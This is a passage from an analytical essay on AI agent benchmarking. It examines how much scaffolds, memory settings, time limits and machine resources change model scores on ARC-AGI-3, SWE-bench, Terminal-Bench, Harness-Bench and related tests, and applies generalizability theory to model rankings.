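| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 |
| StrongReject (resisting misuse) | 87.9% | 90.9% | 3.0 |
| LawBench (legal knowledge) | 67.5% | 67.6% | 0.1 |
| Reasoning-Gym-Easy (puzzles) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 0.0 |
| HumanEvalFix (short code repairs) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

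The average gain is 2.0 points, compared with 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.24. HumanEvalFix shouldn't count, since no scaffold can improve on 100%, and leaving it out raises the ratio to 0.29. The largest gain came on software repair, the suite most like the command-line work that the search used.

Huang and colleagues describe the transfer only as selective, but even that may overstate it. The MMMLU and StrongReject scores are consistent with one extra correct answer out of 33, and the SWE-Bench Pro scores with one extra success out of 17. It's also hard to see why lessons from a command line should make a model better at resisting misuse. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that larger tests are necessary.

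The gains with other models are bigger. On Terminal-Bench, six models that the search had not used improved by 10 points on average, slightly more than the original model did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned changes do not merely suit the quirks of one model. That is reasonable, but the tasks stayed the same, so we can learn little from this result about how much task knowledge the scaffold contains.

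### General-purpose scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

If general support travels well, scaffolds for everyday work should help on games that their builders never considered. The evidence is a scatter of scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The scaffolds in this table all began with some other purpose:

| Scaffold | Original purpose | Model | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Programming | GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.6% |
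| OpenClaw | General use | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2% |
| Hermes | General use | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.25% |
| Continual Harness | Playing Pokémon | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.54% |
| Claude Code | Programming | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3% |
| Strands | Business software | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% |

The models differ too much for the table to rank the scaffolds. Two comparisons hold the model fixed, but their results conflict on whether specialised scaffolds do better.

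Wang and colleagues compared the coding scaffolds with VISTA, a visual scaffold specialised for ARC-AGI-3, after switching off VISTA's ability to build up a memory. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code averaged 44.3% and the reduced VISTA 43.3%. VISTA did better on 12 games, Claude Code did better on 11, and they tied on two. Some of the differences were large. VISTA scored 100% on one game where Claude Code scored 10.5%, but only 0.6% on TR87, where Claude Code scored 71.4%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, VISTA scored more than four times as high as Codex, at 21.1% against 4.6%.

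The other comparison is between Continual Harness and Hermes, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a scaffold that lets the model save memories, write reusable programs, create helper agents and revise its own prompt as it plays. The scaffold was first used on two Pokémon games. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten and his co-workers changed when it rebuilds the prompt, made it review its notes after every completed level and every lost game, and added a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to each memory. None of these changes includes a rule of any game, but Karten and his co-workers made them knowing which benchmark came next, so this isn't a test of an unaltered Pokémon scaffold.

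Continual Harness scored more than twice as much as Hermes, the generic scaffold, but completed fewer levels, 64 against 70. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness used on average 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, while Hermes used 15.3 times as many. ARC Prize squares the efficiency, so a level completed at Hermes's average pace scores less than half a percent. Their stopping rules also differed, with Hermes allowed up to 10,000 actions per game and Continual Harness at most 5,000.

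Karten reports that 62% of Continual Harness's actions came from programs the model had saved earlier in the run. This suggests that most of the game knowledge came from the model, and that people supplied a good way to store and reuse it.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the vendor Strands Agents, attributes that score to the same minimal scaffold that developers use in everyday products, and contrasts it with 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 without a scaffold. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, so the 30.16% comes from games that Strands couldn't use. The gap of nearly 70 points therefore reflects both the scaffold and the different games.

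The published code also contains more than an everyday scaffold. A program written for ARC-AGI-3 turns the grid into text, saves the current board and a log of the game, and carries out the moves that the agent writes to a file. The agent's tools follow PRO-LONG, a research design that keeps the game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. None of this explains how to win a particular game, and the agent itself wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, so Opus 5 probably worked out most of the solutions. But the post doesn't include the system prompt, a likely place for human advice, and it mentions no outside check of the score.

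Even an honest score near 100% on the public games is weak evidence of transfer, because anyone can study those games before building a scaffold. ARC Prize lists a score of 95.3% for its own scaffold, which has as much human intelligence built in as possible. By the end of July 2026, three community entries had reported scores of 99% or more. At that level, scores on the public set can no longer distinguish a scaffold full of answers from a general one.

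### A limit on the gap between public and hidden scores

ARC Prize's testing policy addresses this problem. Before accepting a new score from an outside team, ARC Prize runs the system on its semi-private games, which the public can't see but which reach model providers during testing. The result must be within 15 percentage points of the public score for ARC-AGI-3, 10 for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2. A system that scores 99.95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would need about 85% on the semi-private ones.

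This rule is a transfer test with the public games as design tasks, and it is demanding only at high scores. A scaffold that scores 12% on the public games and 0% on the hidden ones would satisfy the rule because the gap is only 12 points, even though none of its benefit carried over. A minimum transfer ratio would catch that case, provided ARC Prize also measured the model's score without the scaffold.

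The right allowance depends on which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given two answers. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones. The current policy states that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. If so, a system that scores 10 points lower on the hidden games has done worse than the 10-point gap suggests, yet it still falls within the limit. ARC Prize also warns in the policy that a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private games have leaked.

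### Deciding what counts as new

Someone always has to judge how different the new tasks are. Playing wordless grid games may be closer to repairing software than it seems, because agents often play by writing programs that analyse the board. ARC Prize describes The Duck as treating each game "like an interactive coding problem". Claude Code's 44.3% on these games may therefore show less transfer than it first appears to. ARC Prize's program-length check for games that are too alike offers some guidance, but it compares solutions to tasks, and transfer also depends on how an agent finds those solutions.

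Tasks can also differ in content but share the same format. Every ARC-AGI-3 game uses the same grid size, the same colours and the same few kinds of action. Code that picks out objects on such a grid would help on all 135 games, including the private ones, but almost nowhere else. Its transfer ratio could be close to 1 within the benchmark and close to 0 outside it. ARC Prize calls a scaffold with strategies for its games in general "domain-specific overfitting", and testing on hidden games of the same format can't reveal it.

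Ceilings distort comparisons between models as well as between tasks. On the 450 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet gained 3.4 points, 39% of GPT-5.4's gain of 8.8. But Sonnet started from a higher score and could gain at most 29.8 points, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet gained 11% of the points available to it and GPT-5.4 gained 18%, so by this measure Sonnet's gain was 63% of GPT-5.4's. This correction assumes every remaining point is equally easy to gain, but the last few tasks in a benchmark are usually the hardest or the most faulty.

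The 22 public games outside the Duke team's three design games were a fair test of its scaffold because the team couldn't see them at the time. Anyone can now download them, so a builder who wants to repeat the experiment needs unpublished games.

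## How far one model's score moves from scaffold to scaffold

Score spread is easier to measure than transfer because it doesn't require unseen tasks. Public leaderboards often already contain the data, because different teams enter the same model in their own scaffolds.

### One model in nine scaffolds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed SWE-bench's public leaderboards as of 30 July 2026. The Verified leaderboard had 134 submissions, all with results on the same 500 tasks, but only 61 named a single model in a usable form. After cleaning up the names by hand, Liu and colleagues had 34 scaffolds and 30 models, in 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

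Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%. The top thirty on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points, so a change of scaffold could move a model past many others. For scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median range across models was 12.0 points. In the five cases where the same scaffold and model appeared more than once, the median range was 5.4 points.

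Ranges are a poor basis for judging whether the scaffold matters more than the model, because they grow with the number of scores. On average, nine scores from a normal distribution span about 2.6 times as much as two. Liu and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each scaffold and each model. The model effects spanned 47.9 points and the scaffold effects 37.6. This fit explains 98.9% of the variation between combinations, but it estimates 16 numbers from only 20 combinations and would explain about 79% even if the scores were random. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two effects are of similar size.

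None of these figures measures how much a model's score would change if someone moved it from one scaffold to another, because teams choose which model to use, how long to tune the scaffold for it and which results to submit. If one team spends six months fitting its scaffold to Claude and another tries Claude for an afternoon, the gap between their scores reflects the extra work as well as the designs. A third team that copied the better design for a different model might gain much less. The spread in scores also shrinks if teams withhold disappointing results, and it can grow if a team runs its system several times and submits the highest-scoring run.

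Entries with the same label can also be quite different systems. The leaderboard lists the scaffold epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and those entries solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a range of 23.2 percentage points.

The spread among epam-ai-run's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakens the evidence that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Liu and colleagues made nine comparisons, each with two scaffolds and two models, and found a statistically significant model–scaffold interaction in six. In one of the six, epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The lead of 95 uses the average of epam-ai-run's three submissions, and would have been 30 with the lowest or 146 with the highest. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of the 500 tasks but not for differences between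 submissions, so this interaction may only reflect how developed the scaffold was when the team submitted its results. In another comparison, the scaffold that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with GPT-4o. That interaction would shrink from 75.5 tasks to about 10 if epam-ai-run's lowest submission replaced the average.

### Changing only the scaffold

A controlled comparison removes the differences between teams, because one group runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, did this on a small scale with τ-bench, the customer-service test. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the test, on 15 retail tasks, and changed only the setting that selects the scaffold. These are the average scores:

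| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.267 |

The models' ranking depends on the scaffold. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under act and comes last under react. But its swing of 0.267 is only four tasks. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now passed. If the other results are about as noisy as that one rerun suggests, the highest and lowest scores from four identical scaffolds would differ by about 0.14 on average, so chance could explain much of the spread.

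Zhang and colleagues also tested the difference between the best and worst scaffolds for each model, and none of the three differences was significant. The react scaffold came last with all three models, but by chance alone the same scaffold would come last all three times in about one case in 16. They calculate that the scaffold explains 2.9% of the variation in outcomes and the model 0.8%. These figures hardly support even their conclusion that the scaffold matters more on this test, because independent coin flips, with no real effects, would give on average about 1.7% for the scaffold and 1.1% for the model.

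In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and the 95% interval excluded zero only for the largest gap. Token use per solved task varied much more, by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds.

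Each of the three scaffolds also tended to fail in its own way, and did so with both models. Goose runs failed mostly because of faulty reasoning. OpenHands-SDK runs failed because of poor checking or because they reached the turn limit, while OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out. These differences matter to anyone paying for the system, but the pass rate hardly reflects them.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with ten models in seven scaffolds. Its 274 general tasks include cleaning sales data, recovering a failed service and reviewing expenses against a company policy, with partial credit for each finished piece. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. No scaffold was best for every model,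 and models with higher average scores tended to vary less.

In these results, the choice of model affects the score more than the choice of scaffold. The median range in scores is 7.0 points for one model across scaffolds and 12.6 points for one scaffold across models. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the range across scaffolds is the larger one.

The gaps widen if only fully completed tasks count, reaching 13.5 points for both GLM models and 9.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score. Some of this must be chance, because each combination of model and scaffold ran only once. About 26% of runs earned full credit. At that rate, if seven identical scaffolds each ran 274 independent tasks, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 7 points on average. The gap expected from chance should be smaller here because all the scaffolds had the same tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.1 points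 could still be largely chance.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator could improve results by matching scaffolds to models. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested the choice on the others. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14. A bad match like Qwen and Goose hurts performance badly, but once a model has a decent scaffold, choosing the best one for it adds little.

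*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, separates the effects of models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks. It finds that picking the best scaffold raises scores about as much as picking the best model.

### Why the estimates differ

These results could all be correct, because they come from different samples of scaffolds, models and tasks. SWE-bench's entries range from a simple retrieval program from 2023 to products that teams tuned for the test in 2025. Harness-Bench compares recent versions of seven general-purpose scaffolds, which probably have more in common. Testing fewer scaffolds also tends to produce a smaller range. If scaffolds varied equally in both experiments, the range across the three on Terminal-Bench Pro would be only about 63% of the range across the seven in Harness-Bench.

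The gain from picking the best model likewise depends on how weak the others are. Adding one very old model to a comparison makes the choice of model seem more important without changing anything about the scaffolds.

Harness-Bench also shows directly that the effect of changing scaffolds depends on the tasks, so there is no single "scaffold effect" for these studies to agree on. On its general tasks, Kimi K3's scores ranged over 9.5 points across seven scaffolds. On a separate set of 26 multimodal tasks, which involve non-text material such as images, its scores in the same scaffolds ranged from 28.1 in Codex to 72.7 in OpenClaw. Even with only 26 tasks, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 45 points.

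### When a scaffold changes the ranking

Models' scores can vary widely between scaffolds without changing which model ranks higher on a leaderboard. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50% in one scaffold. If a second scaffold adds 10 points to both, A still leads by 70 to 60. If it instead adds 5 points to A and 20 to B, B leads by 70 to 65. The ranking changes because the second scaffold helps B more than A, which is a model–scaffold interaction.

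Generalizability theory makes this distinction precise. Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set it out in 1972 for psychological tests, where a person's result can depend on the questions and on who marks the answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a Stanford-led study of October 2026, applies the theory to agents, treating the model as the test-taker, tasks as the questions, and scaffolds as the markers.

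The study works with log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of success and 1 means about 73%. For model $m$ in scaffold $a$ on task $i$, the log-odds are a sum:

$$\eta_{ima} = \beta_0 + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_{im} + u_{ia} + u_{ma}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The next three terms are how easy the task is, how strong the model is, and how much the scaffold helps in general. The last three are interactions. A model may be unusually good at one task ($u_{im}$), a scaffold may be especially helpful on one task ($u_{ia}$), and a model and a scaffold may work especially well together ($u_{ma}$).

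To compare models $m$ and $m'$ in the same scaffold on the same task, subtract one sum from the other:

$$\eta_{ima} - \eta_{im'a} = (u_m - u_{m'}) + (u_{im} - u_{im'}) + (u_{ma} - u_{m'a})$$

The scaffold's general helpfulness $u_a$ cancels because it is the same for both models. The terms $u_i$ and $u_{ia}$ cancel for the same reason, so only the terms that involve the model can change the ranking.

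Given a full table of scores, the interaction between a model and a scaffold is the pair's score minus the model's average and the scaffold's average, plus the overall average. In Harness-Bench, Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose. Qwen averaged 52.8 over the seven scaffolds, Goose averaged 62.5 over the ten models, and the overall average was 65.0. The interaction is $25.9 - 52.8 - 62.5 + 65.0 = -24.4$, so the pair scored about 24 points less than one would expect from the model and the scaffold separately.

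The theory then treats each kind of effect as a random draw and asks how much it varies. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance of model strength, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ the variance of the task–model interaction and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance of the model–scaffold interaction. What remains, $\sigma_e^2$, is mostly luck. If every model runs in $n_a$ scaffolds on $n_i$ tasks, the reliability of the resulting model ranking is

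$$E\rho_M^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i\,n_a}}$$

A value of 1 means that the ranking reflects only the models' strength, and a value near 0 means that it is almost pure noise. More tasks reduce the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but only more scaffolds can reduce the third. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes

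$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Suppose the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5. With one scaffold, the reliability is $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.67. With four, it is $1/(1+0.125)$, or 0.89. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a test with reliability 0.67 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 80% of the time, and one with reliability 0.89 does so about 89% of the time. Adding tasks can't raise the one-scaffold figure above about 80%.

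Someone who wants to rank whole systems faces an easier problem. A model that does well because it suits its scaffold is good news for the buyer of that system, so the interaction counts as part of what the test should measure, and so does the scaffold's general helpfulness. Let $V$ be the sum of those two variances and the variance of model strength. Let $W$ be the sum of the variances that more tasks average out, which are the two task interactions and luck. The reliability for systems is then

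$$E\rho_{MA}^2 = \frac{V}{V + W/n_i}$$

With unlimited tasks, the last term in the denominator goes to zero and the reliability is 1. The same results could therefore rank systems perfectly while ranking models with a reliability of only 0.67.

### Nine tests with two or three scaffolds each

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates these variances from 29,923 task attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues. The data cover nine tests, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

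| Test | Scaffolds | Models | Combinations | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
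| USACO | 2 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine tests rank systems reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. The values for models are lower, from 0.148 to 0.841. If we assume normal distributions as before, Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, would put two random models in the right order about 63% of the time, and CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, would do so about 87% of the time. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very little, as the largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

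The study also estimates how closely the scores from two scaffolds agree for the same models on the same tasks. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, is 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). Agreement clearly differs between the two tests, but the intervals are wide, and the Online-Mind2Web data are compatible with anything from almost no agreement to a fair amount.

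Two or three scaffolds are very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one test. Often, few models ran in more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two did. A single model isn't enough to tell whether scaffolds suit some models better than others, so USACO's 0.375 must depend heavily on the statistical method's starting assumptions. The figures for systems don't have this weakness, because they don't require separating a model from its scaffold.

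The scaffolds are also far from a random sample. On most of the tests, one is a generalist and another is a specialist built for that test. On τ-bench Airline, a third is the few-shot agent whose examples file contained test questions. Leaked answers could by themselves produce a model–scaffold interaction if some models copy from examples more readily than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* rules out causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another, partly because the leaderboard's selection of models and scaffolds is uneven.

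A low reliability can also come from the models in the comparison, since very similar models are hard to rank with any scaffold. In the Harness-Bench scores, the agreement between scaffolds is about 0.51 across all ten models. With the same scaffolds and tasks, it rises to 0.77 when Qwen, which caused most of the interaction, is removed. Removing Gemma as well lowers it to 0.33, because Gemma's low scores supplied most of the differences between the remaining models.

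Testing each model in more scaffolds improves the ranking of models, but it multiplies the cost. Spreading the same number of tasks over many tests also helps, because a model's particular strength on one test then affects its rank less. The study projects that using all nine tests instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The combined ranking also agrees fairly well with four outside tests.

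### What produces the spread

Score spread measures how sensitive a model's result is to the scaffolds in the sample, which is different from the human contribution. If every scaffold in a comparison contained the same hint about a game, the spread could be zero even though people had supplied the decisive knowledge. Adding ARC Prize's replay of a human's moves to the comparison would give any model one perfect score on the public games, and therefore a very large spread.

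The spread in total scores can miss a scaffold's effect on individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds can therefore reach the same total by solving different tasks, and the knowledge built into each scaffold may matter a great deal for the tasks that only that scaffold solves.

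When the totals do differ, the size of the gap doesn't show its cause. A 20-point gap can come from task knowledge, a longer time limit or a better memory, so finding the cause requires looking at the runs. Yao and colleagues did this for Qwen's 39-point gap between OpenCode and Goose, and found that part of it came from the name of a file-reading tool, which is not task knowledge. OpenCode offers a tool called "read" for opening files, and Goose does not. In Goose, Qwen kept calling such a tool anyway, while other models used the command line to open the files.

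Qwen's calls to missing tools affected 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected, so they could explain at most about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the plan that the rest of the task depended on.

An evaluator can learn more about the human contribution from the spread in a model's scores when they know how the scaffolds differ. Zhang and colleagues compared ComtradeBench's original scaffold with a version that leaves all the work to the model, on a task with duplicate records. They ran seven models five times in each scaffold and scored the submitted records against the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Every model scored 1 in the original scaffold. Without help from the scaffold's code, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 still scored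 1, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0. The spread was large only for the models that had relied on the code.

GPT-4o was still able to remove duplicates without the code's help. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 of its unaided runs on this task, and in every one it first asked for page 0 of a list that starts at page 1. In 14 runs it went on to get the records and removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up, so it never received any records.

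## Score gains from memory, time and computing resources

Changing the scaffold can raise a model's score by 30 points or more without adding any information about the tasks. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where two OpenAI models scored far higher with a scaffold that improved their memory.

### Two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. The record was 30.16%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI reviewed Sol's games and found that it spent a long time on every move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of this to the official scaffold discarding private reasoning, which forced Sol to work out the game again on every turn.

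OpenAI wrote its own scaffold with two settings switched on, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning gives the model its private reasoning from earlier turns. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

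Neither setting contains a fact about any game, so the scaffold's share of the solution, measured in bits, hardly changed. The score nearly tripled partly because ARC Prize squares efficiency, so halving the number of actions quadruples the score for a level. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 6.25% and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Better memory can therefore raise the score even on levels that the model would have finished anyway.

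OpenAI tested the two settings together, so its result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's record, but the two scores come from different games. Even before OpenAI changed either setting, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the official ones.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

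In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model has to write visible notes about anything it wants to remember, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it replies:

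| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

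The published headline compares the best of six scores in each scaffold, 62.7% at maximum effort in one and 99.9% at high effort in the other. At equal effort, the gap between the scaffolds ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. The differences within the adapter column are too small to mean much, because ARC Prize runs each configuration once and each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points.

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to retain, so most of the gain at that level would have to come from how the adapter keeps the conversation. Astra may also have reasoned in its visible replies, which are part of that conversation.

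The adapter runs scored higher without using more computing, and they cost 34% to 60% less at every effort level. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, and the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on those. A model that remembers its earlier conclusions can use fewer tokens because it doesn't have to work them out again.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a big improvement in the model, but the mismatched comparison overstates it by 37 points.

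A high score is a poor indicator of how much task knowledge a scaffold contains. With the adapter, which contains nothing about the games, Astra scored slightly higher on hidden games than ARC Prize's scaffold, which was deliberately filled with task knowledge, did on the public ones. Memory doesn't guarantee a high score. The OpenClaw system that scored only 5.2% on the public games also had memory and code-execution tools, according to ARC Prize, though its older model may have produced less useful information to store.

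### Two readings of the gap

ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested, and Astra does not yet do it reliably. The gap between its Standard and adapter scores then measures how much it depends on a memory that engineers built. If OpenAI is right that discarding reasoning tests its models poorly, the adapter score reflects the model's own ability, and most of the gap is measurement error.

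The two sides disagree about whether general help with memory should count against a model. Under either reading, people contributed almost no knowledge of the task.

OpenAI's reading has some support in ARC Prize's own testing policy, under which ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for people and AI systems so that neither benefits from extra information or context. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move, which a model can't do if it loses its reasoning after each turn. The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing providers, since it offers all of them the same interface.

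Chollet made a similar concession in a reply that The Decoder reports. He would bar scaffolds that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings open to every user of a provider's interface. He accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, and asked for clear reporting of the settings and the cost. His rule separates task knowledge from general support fairly well. But outsiders can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves or the provider's code that manages it, so they have to trust that a feature sold for all purposes contains nothing about these games.

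### Thirty-two times as long

Time limits can also make one scaffold look much better than another. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap mostly closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

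In an earlier conference abstract on the same audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re put the largest drop at 29.9 points and called the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". That description is a little too strong for the smaller model, where a 5-point gap remained. Still, time was a major constraint across the benchmark, as more than half of all failed attempts at the standard time limit ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

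Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, then levelled off below the stronger models. Few of the strong models' failures at the longest limit were timeouts, so those failures are better evidence about ability than the failures at the standard limit.

Giving every scaffold the same resource limits doesn't rule out resource effects on scores. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official submissions to the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0 had to keep the default limits on time, processors, memory and storage. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores still ranged from 64.7% in Terminus 2 to 78.4% in SageAgent. Some of that gap may come from speed, because a slower scaffold gets less done in the same time.

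A gap that closes with more time could still come from task knowledge. In the earlier example, task-specific advice cuts a typical solution from 80,000 tokens to 10,000. Under a limit of 20,000 tokens, the system passes only with the advice, but if the limit is raised to 10 million, it passes either way and the advice appears worthless. Codex is a general coding product, so its speed probably doesn't come from knowledge of these particular tasks, but extending the time limit can't prove that.

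### A bigger machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six settings for machine resources. The strictest setting shut down a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The most generous had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

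Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't explain all of that increase. The agent also began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory.

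One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, and under a strict memory limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The amount of memory therefore favours some models' approaches over others', much as a scaffold does.

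The effect of extra resources depends on how demanding the tasks are. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines. Wang, Zhang and their colleagues reported several gains from automated scaffold search that are about that small.

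### Equalise first

These results suggest a better way to look for task knowledge. The evaluator first gives the generic scaffold the same memory, time, tokens and tools as the specialised one, and only then adds the task-specific text and code. Let $\Phi(K,R)$ be the score with task-specific content $K$ and resources $R$. If $R_0$ is what the generic scaffold normally has and $R_1$ is what the specialised scaffold has, the whole gain splits into two parts:

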